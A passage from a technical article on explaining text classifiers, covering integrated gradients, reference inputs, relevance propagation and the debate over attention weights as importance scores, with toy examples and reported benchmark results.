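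The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that in another review the other words add up to a logit of −6, so the same word brings the total to 0 and confidence to 0.5. Removing it still lowers confidence by 0.498, but gradient × input now gives 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is more than any probability can change. The word's scores in the two reviews differ by a factor of about 100, although removing it has the same effect in both. This distorts comparisons between texts but not the order of words within one text, because with two labels the same factor p(1 − p) multiplies every word's gradient of the gap between the logits.

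Using logits avoids the flattening at the last step, but the layers before it can flatten too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Its gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The either-word rule has the same problem, because its output can't rise once one of the two words is present.

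### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to measure the slope at many points between a reference input and the real one. For dimension i of the input, the score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here x contains the embeddings of the whole text, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice, a sum replaces the integral:

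1. Choose a reference input, such as zeros for every embedding.
2. Choose a number of steps m, and for each k from 1 to m build the mixed input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient at each mixed input and average the m gradients.
4. Multiply the average by x − x′, dimension by dimension, and add up the results for each word.
5. Add up the scores of all words and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

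The last step checks a property called completeness. Adding up the slope of a function along a path gives the total change in the function, so the exact scores must sum to the difference between the outputs for the text and the reference input. If the computed scores don't, m is too small.

The saturated word shows how this works. With six steps from zero, the contributions to its score are as follows:

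| Logit at the mixed input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The scores sum to 0.374, but confidence rose by 0.498, so six steps are too few. Sixty steps give 0.485. Measuring each slope in the middle of its step instead of at the end gives 0.498 with only six steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

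Integrated gradients fix the saturated score, but they rely on inputs that the classifier never normally receives. In this example, about 91% of the exact score comes from the first half of the path, where the embedding is less than half its normal size. If the score is computed for the logit instead, every part of the path contributes equally and the total is 6.

Completeness does not show that scores are faithful, since a method that gave the whole difference to the first word of every text would also be complete. Enguehard's tests on BERT suggest that completeness has little to do with how well the scores perform. Going from 50 to 250 steps cut the average completeness error from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the top-scored words are removed, only rose from 0.345 to 0.352.

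### The toy classifiers from an all-absent reference

For the toy classifiers, the natural reference input has both words absent. Along the straight path, both variables equal α. The slope of the either-word rule is then 1 − α for each word, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. For the negation rule, the slope is 2α for "not" and −1 + 2α for "bad". These average 1 and 0, respectively.

| Rule and words | Gradient at the full text | Integrated gradients |
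|---|---|---|
| Either-word rule: "gripping", "moving" | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Negation rule: "not", "bad" | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The first column shows the effect of changing one word in the full text while the other stays the same. The second column divides between the words the total change in output from an empty text to the full one, with all words added gradually and together. An editor can use the first column to see what would happen if she cut "gripping", and the second to see where the positive output came from.

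The score for "bad" is zero because the word's effects along the path cancel out. It lowered the output over the first half, while "not" was still weak, and raised it by the same amount over the second half. A highlighted sentence would show "bad" as neutral, just as it would show a word that had no effect.

The straight path is also a choice, and other paths can give different scores. If "bad" fades in completely before "not", the scores are −1 for "bad" and 2 for "not". In the opposite order, "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets 1. Both pairs satisfy completeness because each sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and as the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give other sets of axioms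 that only integrated gradients satisfies in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Such proofs can justify the formula, but they don't show whether a network's response to half-faded words is related to its response to real ones.

### Choosing a reference input for text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text. They chose zeros for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they acknowledge that the result is not a valid input. They used the text reference to examine a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores linked "how many" to a numeric answer, as expected, but they also linked the name "charles" to a yes/no answer.

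Other possible references are padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and real texts from the training data. One can also average the scores over several references. The averaged scores then sum to the model's output for the text minus its average output for the references, according to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024).

The toy phrase "not bad" shows how much the scores can depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is "bad" alone, the output rises from −1 to +1, so "not" gets 2 and "bad" gets 0. If the reference is "not" alone, the output rises from 0 to +1, so "bad" gets 1 and "not" gets 0.

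It therefore helps to run the classifier on the reference input before computing any scores. If it labels a row of mask tokens as negative with a confidence of 0.9, the scores for the probability of "negative" can't sum to more than 0.1 for any review, however negative, because the reference already accounts for 0.9 of that probability.

Enguehard recommends the mask token for models such as BERT, which are trained to treat it as a stand-in for any word. The padding token isn't trained this way, and its embedding could happen to be close to that of a real word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) used the padding token. Both papers tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on SST sentences and removed the top-scored 20% of words. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients was 0.248 with padding tokens and 0.445 with mask tokens.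 Gradient × input, which doesn't use a reference token, scored 0.112 in both papers, so the two tests seem comparable and the choice of reference token probably explains most of the gap.

### Paths near real words

Sanyal and Ren were mainly concerned with the path. A point halfway between the embedding of "good" and the padding token may be far from the embedding of any word, which makes it an out-of-distribution input, and the gradient there may be meaningless. Their discretized integrated gradients replace the straight line with a path through the neighbourhood of real words. For each word, the method works backwards from the real embedding:

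1. Look up the nearest words in the vocabulary and pick one of them as an anchor.
2. Adjust the anchor's embedding where necessary, so that every dimension moves towards the reference and never back.
3. Use the adjusted embedding as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points.

They tried three models on three sets of film reviews and reported better results than integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. The points on the path were closer to real words but did not coincide with them. For DistilBERT on SST, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23.

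It is less clear that closeness to real words explains the improvement. The correlation between this distance and the test results averaged only 0.32 over the nine combinations and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Sanyal and Ren also tried picking the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, masking the top-scored words changed the log-probability of the predicted label by −0.446 with integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 with the best version of their method. Random anchors therefore achieved about 90% of the improvement on that dataset, although a path that jumps between unrelated words is hardly a natural way to remove a sentence gradually.

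Enguehard repeated the comparison with mask tokens as the reference, and the result reversed. Plain integrated gradients had the higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. On this evidence, users of BERT-like models should change the reference input before trying a more complicated path. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) have since proposed another path that stays near real words, and they report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures.

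Enguehard sees a different problem with the straight path. All words fade together, so the mixed sentence may lose its meaning or take on another one. His alternative, sequential integrated gradients, fades one word at a time from the mask token to the real word and keeps the others intact. It had higher comprehensiveness than plain integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations.

But this score is nearly the same as the older leave-one-out score with a mask token as the replacement. By completeness, a word's total along its own path equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked, which is the leave-one-out score apart from rescaling and approximation error. Running the classifier once per word gives the same number without gradients. Like leave-one-out, the score also underrates redundant words. Enguehard's results are therefore better read as evidence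 that leave-one-out with mask tokens does well in this kind of test.

### Noisy gradients

The gradient can also differ a lot between nearby inputs, because a network's output has many small bends. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed for images in 2017, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. For text, the noise has to be added to the embeddings, and the noisy embeddings again don't correspond to any words.

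Averaging smooths out small bends but does little to fix saturation. Under the either-word rule, the slope for "gripping" is 1 − m, so if the noise around m = 1 averages to zero, the slope does too. The user also has to choose the amount of noise. With too little, the gradients stay noisy, and with too much, the average is taken over inputs that have little to do with the text.

### Relevance propagation

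Layer-wise relevance propagation needs neither a path nor noise. It starts with the logit and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer, the shares of all neurons add up to the logit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. In a layer that computes weighted sums, each neuron j divides its share R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

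R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (Σ_k x_k w_kj ± ε)] × R_j

Here x_i is the value of input i and w_ij is its weight in neuron j. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a share of 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a share of 2, they would receive 60 and −58. The small number ε, which takes the sign of the sum, is meant to limit such large values.

Activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's output, pass their share of the relevance back unchanged, so a flat stretch that would make the gradient zero doesn't stop it. However, this replaces the arbitrary choice of a reference input with an arbitrary choice of rules. According to Sarpong and Commey, the rule above gives the same scores as gradient × input in simple networks that have no constant terms and whose activation functions only set negative values to zero.

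Transformers need an extra rule because each position in an attention layer receives a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the text. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the vector. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how to compute the resulting scores as the input times a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful scores than alternative methods on several models, including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the vectors.

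*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the equal split. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 instead. Both versions return the same output for every input, so a score meant to explain the output should be the same for both. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both versions, and integrated gradients from zero give each number 8. The paper also compares two such versions of a small attention network for handwritten digits, whose AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

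They then compared the methods on BERT. The first two columns below show the average correlation with leave-one-out. The other two show the result of a deletion test, which is the model's output when the lowest-scored words are deleted first minus its output when the top-scored words are deleted first. Higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion test, SST | Deletion test, IMDB |
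|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. use leave-one-out as the standard and conclude that passing relevance through the attention weights causes much of AttnLRP's error. But leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long reviews, because they tend to repeat their praise or criticism. On IMDB, both kinds of relevance propagation did about twice as well as leave-one-out in the deletion test, so their weak correlation with leave-one-out may count in their favour.

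Integrated gradients did badly on both measures, which is hard to reconcile with Enguehard's results for BERT on the same two collections of reviews. A difference in reference input could explain the conflict. Until someone settles this, a claim about how well integrated gradients work on BERT is incomplete without the reference input.

### Gradient scores on larger language models

Most of these tests used BERT and related models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested gradient scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models that generate text. These models classify a review by generating a label word, so the scores explain the output for that word. Huang and Chan also tested the scores on two tasks in which the models wrote longer texts.

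Huang and Chan set word embeddings to zero at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text on average. In one test high-scored words were more likely to stay, and in the other they were more likely to go. These are the averages over five datasets, with the results for the two models separated by a slash:

| Score | Keeping high-scored words | Removing high-scored words |
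|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.500 / 0.467 | 0.878 / 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 / 0.467 | 0.878 / 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 / 0.458 | 0.864 / 0.499 |
| Random numbers | 0.427 / 0.365 | 0.779 / 0.499 |

Higher is better in both tests. The three gradient methods were almost equal, so the extra computation for integrated gradients did not improve the results here. They clearly beat random numbers when high-scored words were kept, but when those words were removed, they beat random numbers on only one of the two models. On SST sentences, random numbers did better than all three methods on both models in the removal test.

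These results don't show whether the scores or the test failed, because zeroed embeddings are out-of-distribution inputs. Huang and Chan also computed integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary for much smaller networks. Enguehard's results suggest that more steps would have changed little on BERT, but the completeness check is needed before assuming the same for a model many times its size.

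## Attention weights as importance scores

Many classifiers compute attention weights as part of every prediction, so these weights need no extra calculations afterward, unlike leave-one-out and gradient scores. An attention weight is the share that the vector at one position receives in a weighted average inside the model. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like a division of credit among the words, and many researchers displayed them that way in the second half of the 2010s.

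### A classifier with a single attention layer

In the simplest design, an encoder turns the embeddings into one hidden vector h_t for each of the T words. The attention layer computes a score s_t for every hidden vector, softmax turns these scores into weights α_t, and the last layer receives only the weighted average:

α_t = exp(s_t) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T)]

logit = θ · (α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T)

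Here θ is a list of numbers that the last layer learned in training. Models differ in how they compute s_t. Scaled dot-product attention uses h_t · q / √m, where q is a learned vector with m entries. Additive attention uses a · tanh(W h_t), where a and W are also learned.

Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, the logit is a sum over words:

logit = α_1 v_1 + … + α_T v_T, with v_t = θ · h_t

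The word's value, v_t, is the logit that the model would return if this word received all the attention. (If the last layer also adds a constant, the constant can be included in every value, since the weights add up to 1.) Each word contributes its attention weight times its value, so the weight alone does not determine the contribution.

Here is an invented example in which a positive logit means a positive review:

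| Word | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Logit without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| "but" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| "slow" | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.73 |

The logit is 0.56, so the classifier labels "superb but slow" as positive. The word "but" has the largest attention weight, yet it adds only 0.06 to the logit. "Slow" pushes towards the negative label, but its weight doesn't show this because attention weights have no sign.

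The last column removes a word and divides the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Without "but", the logit more than doubles, because most of the freed weight goes to "superb". If the other hidden vectors stay the same, removing word t lowers the logit by

α_t (v_t − logit) / (1 − α_t)

The effect of removing a word therefore depends on how far its value is from the logit of the whole text. If the two are equal, removing the word has no effect, however large its weight. The weights add up to 1 even in a text made up entirely of filler words, so a large weight doesn't show that the model found any evidence.

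### Jain and Wallace's two requirements

Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the first systematic test of attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They set two requirements. Attention weights should agree with other importance scores, such as gradients and leave-one-out, and changing the weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stayed the same, the new weights would explain it equally well.

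They compared two kinds of encoder. A BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so each hidden vector can depend on every word. An averaging encoder computes each hidden vector from only one word's embedding. For the first requirement, they used the Kendall correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.4, two rankings without ties agree on 70% of the pairs.

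These are the average correlations with the attention weights for one class of each text classification dataset. AG News and 20 Newsgroups are topic classification tasks here, and the last two datasets contain hospital discharge summaries:

| Dataset and class | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
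| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News, world | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes, not diabetic | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Across all tasks, including question answering and natural language inference, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders. In text classification alone, the correlation for averaging encoders ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

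The figures for the averaging encoder are high partly because of how the scores are defined. Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of gradient × input and held the attention weights fixed. In the averaging model, this score is the attention weight multiplied by a factor common to all words and a quantity that depends only on the word itself, so the rankings by score and by attention weight are bound to be similar. The removal formula also contains the attention weight, α_t. In a BiLSTM, changing one word alters the hidden vectors of the others, which weakens the link between these scores and the attention weights.

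One objection is that the correlation counts all words equally. A film review of 179 words, the average in this version of IMDB, has many words that hardly matter, and their order may be mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree with the other scores on the top few words. They reply that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. They don't claim that either of those scores is correct, and a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

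To test the second requirement, they changed only the attention weights in the trained model. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held a large share of the attention. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

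In one negative review, the model's own attention weights highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The alternative weights highlighted "was" instead, and the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the alternative weights would conclude, rather absurdly, that "was" made the model classify the review as negative.

The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as a mention of the disease, are strong evidence for that label, so the prediction changes sharply when those words get less weight.

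### Why the weights can move without changing the output

If every word has the same value, the attention weights don't affect the logit. If the values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the logit will be between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever the weights are. An encoder that mixes context can make the values this similar by copying the evidence from "waste" into the hidden vectors of its neighbours, including "was".

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, checked whether BiLSTMs overwrite a word with its context. They passed each hidden vector through the last layer by itself, as if its word had all the attention. In a sentence they plot, most words gave nearly the same probability as the full model. They then trained other BiLSTMs with a penalty on the distance between each hidden vector and its word's embedding, which discourages this overwriting. They call this method tying.

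The table shows their results for additive attention. The middle columns give the average probability from a single word in the ordinary and the tied model, where 0.5 means no preference for either label. The last two give the drop in F1 score, in percentage points, from shuffling the weights. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms.

| Dataset | Single word, ordinary | Single word, tied | F1 drop, ordinary | F1 drop, tied |
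|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.887 | 0.615 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 0.577 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| SST | 0.712 | 0.586 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 0.533 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 0.531 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points when the weights were not shuffled, and it made the models much more sensitive to shuffling on most datasets. This is good evidence that mixed context is a large part of the explanation. The median changes can understate the effect of shuffling. Many individual outputs barely change, but the fourth column shows that shuffling lowers an ordinary BiLSTM's score on IMDB by 13.4 points, so the trained weights do affect its predictions.

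Tutek and Šnajder recommend such penalties to anyone who wants to read attention weights as explanations. But this requires training a new model, whose weights still lack a sign and leave out the values. They also tried ordinary three-layer BiLSTMs, for which shuffling lowered the score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDB. They call these results preliminary, but the results fit the idea that deeper encoders mix context more thoroughly.

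### Removing weights until the decision flips

A defender of attention could answer that the weights are meant to rank only the hidden vectors that the attention layer receives, not the original words. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran only the last layer. Without rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

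Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted ratings on five- or ten-point scales. Some had one attention layer over all words. Others first combined the words of each sentence and then weighted the sentences. In these models, they tested only the sentence weights. The encoders were either recurrent, like a BiLSTM, or convolutional, which limits the context to two neighbours on each side. They trained 16 models by combining the two designs, two encoders and four datasets, and also trained models without an encoder.

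Serrano and Smith began by comparing the top weight with a randomly chosen one. Removing the top weight nearly always had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. But the effect was often tiny. In the recurrent sentence models, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith, since these models usually divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer. One reason may be redundancy, as in the either-word rule. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough for the model to label it correctly.

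They therefore removed weights one after another, from the highest ranked down, until the label changed. If attention ranks the hidden vectors well, the label should change after few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random ranking, ranking by the gradient of the confidence with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by that gradient times the weight.

The invented review shows why the orders differ. The gradient of the logit with respect to a weight is the word's value, and the gradient times the weight is the word's contribution. Ranking by either one puts "superb" first, and removing it makes the logit negative. Ranking by attention weight puts "but" first. Removing "but" raises the logit to 1.25, and the label flips only after a second removal.

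The attention order usually flipped the label with fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, gradients were faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention was. None of these orders necessarily finds the smallest set of removals that flips the label, so the comparison can show that attention is a poor guide to importance, but not that gradients are a good one.

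The encoder mattered here too. Recurrent models with attention over words often kept their predicted label until a large fraction of the attention weights had been removed. Convolutional models changed labels earlier, and models without an encoder much earlier still. For models without an encoder, removing weights in order of attention worked about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better, although ordering by the product of the two was still often the most efficient.

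### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but made two arguments against the second requirement.

The first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained component computes them from the hidden vectors, and training adjusts that component together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights for each text separately. With 179 hidden vectors to combine into a single number, many combinations unsurprisingly give the same result. To show that "was" could have been the highlighted word, one would need a model that computes such weights itself for every text.

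The second argument is that an explanation need not be unique. If several sets of weights would lead to the same output, the set the model used may still be informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that a plausible account of a prediction doesn't have to be the only one. They grant that uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which words were responsible for the output, and they call for better experiments on that question.

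They began with a baseline. They trained the same BiLSTM with every weight fixed at the same value, so that attention could play no part, and compared the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

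The model hardly needs attention on the two news datasets, so being able to change the weights there without hurting performance proves little. The later tests exclude both datasets but keep SST as a borderline case. Anyone who plans to display attention weights can also check whether their model needs attention, which requires training one more model.

To measure how much the weights vary by chance, they also trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of training. On SST the weights were similar from seed to seed. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases differed considerably, which makes the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. But this variation doesn't support using attention weights as importance scores either. The eight models may have relied on different words, or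 their weights may be partly arbitrary, and this comparison can't show which.

In the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler model as a guide. This model processes each word by itself, with no access to its neighbours, and averages the results with weights that someone else supplies. The F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
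|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned for itself, so they carry information about which words are useful for the task, even to a model of a different design. This is evidence against the view that attention weights are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that they explain the BiLSTM's own predictions, because a word can be useful to the simple model without having driven the BiLSTM's output. The BiLSTM also reads the whole text, so its weights may give the simple model some context that it otherwise lacks.

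The adversarial weights in the bottom row come from the fourth test, which meets the demand for a model that computes the alternative weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to give the same outputs as the first while keeping its attention as different as possible, with a setting λ that controls the trade-off:

loss = change in output − λ × distance between the attention weights

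This model's weights were a much worse guide than the originals on three datasets, but just as good on the anemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the small number of informative words in the anemia texts, which made it hard for the adversarial model to shift weight away from them. Its weights did stay closer to the originals on that task.

The fourth test also supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the adversarial model in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly higher than the original's 0.902, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, out of a possible 0.69. The two BiLSTMs therefore have nearly the same outputs but very different highlights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such models exist and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation of a model. They add that the text-by-text search exaggerates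 how easily the weights can change.

Jain and Wallace showed that a word highlighted in an attention map need not be responsible for the output, and the results from adversarial models confirm this under stricter conditions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training produces weights that favour useful words, and that some of the datasets used in the debate were unsuitable. Neither result shows that a weight of 0.6 measures how much the word mattered.

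Later evidence in favour of attention has a similar limit. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each hidden vector carries about the model's output. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, vectors with higher weights carried more information, but the ranking was unreliable when weights were similar. They grouped the vectors by attention rank across many texts, so the result holds on average and may not hold for a particular review. The result is also about hidden vectors, and a word's hidden vector can contain information from other words.

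### From one attention layer to many

Transformers repeat the averaging many times. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate weights and averages in parallel. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for one text. Each table has a row for every token, containing the weights used to compute that token's new vector. BERT classifiers usually base their prediction on the final vector of a special classification token at the start of the text, so many people display that token's row from the last layer, averaged over the heads. Taking the largest weight over the heads instead can give quite different highlights.

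The last layer's weights have the same problem as the BiLSTM's, because eleven earlier layers have already mixed context into each token's vector. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens by multiplying the attention tables of successive layers. Skip connections add each token's old vector to the attention layer's output. Rollout accounts for them, usually by averaging each table with one in which every token gives all its weight to itself.

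Suppose that in the second of two layers the classification token gives weight 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to "bad". In the first layer, "not" gives all its weight to "bad", and the other two tokens each give all their weight to themselves. After the averaging, the classification token's second-layer weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad". In the first layer, "not" now splits its weight equally between itself and "bad". Multiplying the two layers' weights together gives "not" a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and "bad" a score of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. "Bad" scores higher, although its second-layer weight was only a quarter of that of "not".

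Rollout corrects for the mixing of positions but doesn't account for what the vectors contain. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-weighted attention as a partial remedy, also in 2020. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so a token with a large weight but a very short vector gets a low score. In the invented review, where each vector amounts to a single number, this would give "superb" 0.6, "slow" 0.1 and "but" 0.06. The order is much better, but like gradient norms, these scores have no sign, so "slow" still appears to support the positive label. In a real model, a long vector can also point in a direction that has no effect on the prediction.

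Bastings and Filippova took a more radical position in the same year. They ask in their paper's title why anyone should use attention as an explanation when there are saliency methods, which compute scores, such as gradients, for the input words themselves. They argue that to find out which words mattered to the output, one should use a method that covers the whole path from the words to the output. The argument is sound, but such a method can still be wrong, as the problems with saturation and reference inputs show.

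### What gradients and LIME add, in formulas

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, made the comparison exact for a small transformer with one layer. For a single head, and in the notation used here, the gradient with respect to the embedding of word t is

α_t × [A + (v_t − logit) × B]

where A and B are vectors that depend on the model's learned numbers and are the same for every word. Changing an embedding has two effects. It changes the word's value, which the first term describes, and it changes how much attention the word receives, which the second term describes. Extra attention raises the logit only if the word's value is above the current logit, for the same reason that removing "but" raised it.

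The dot product of this gradient with the embedding simplifies to

gradient × input = α_t × [v_t + s_t (v_t − logit)]

In the invented review, attention scores s_t of 1.10 for "superb", 1.79 for "but" and 0 for "slow" would produce the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Gradient × input is then 1.07, −0.43 and −0.10, so "but", the word with the most attention, gets the most negative score.

Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, which removes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts in which no word occurs twice, a word's LIME score is approximately 1.5 times the difference between its contribution α_t v_t and the contribution LIME's placeholder token would make in the same position. The score is zero if the two contributions are equal, so the choice of placeholder matters for LIME, as it does for leave-one-out. With several heads, both formulas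 are averaged over them.

Both scores therefore contain the attention weight, which explains why they often correlate with it, but they also contain the value and its sign. In one example review, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Only the two attention scores ranked "popular" first.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute for their model, because the formula shows what attention leaves out. The proofs cover one layer without skip connections or further nonlinear steps, so they don't show that gradients or LIME are accurate for BERT. But more layers are unlikely to make the raw attention weights more informative. They also cite a study of small transformers trained on a formal language of matching brackets, in which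 a layer's attention weights could be almost random while accuracy stayed high.

### Contrast-CAT

Recent methods often keep attention as one ingredient among several. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, start from a token's activation, the vector that a layer outputs at its position. Their method scores a text as follows:

1. Take a reference text from the training data to which the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 for the label in question.
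2. At each layer, subtract the reference activation from the token's own activation, and compute the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the output.
3. Multiply the result by the average attention that the token receives in that layer, and add up the layers.
4. Repeat this with 30 reference texts, which gives 30 sets of scores.
5. Test each set by removing its top-scored tokens one by one. Keep only the sets that lower the confidence by at least one standard deviation more than the average set does, and average those.

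The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the text shares with texts of other classes. It serves the same purpose as the reference input in integrated gradients, but uses real sentences instead of zeros or mask tokens.

To compare methods, they removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest scores first, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. The figures below summarise the drop over all percentages for BERT, and higher is better. AttCAT and TIS are the strongest earlier methods in the comparison, and both also use activations. Amazon and Yelp are collections of customer reviews.

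| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Attention rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
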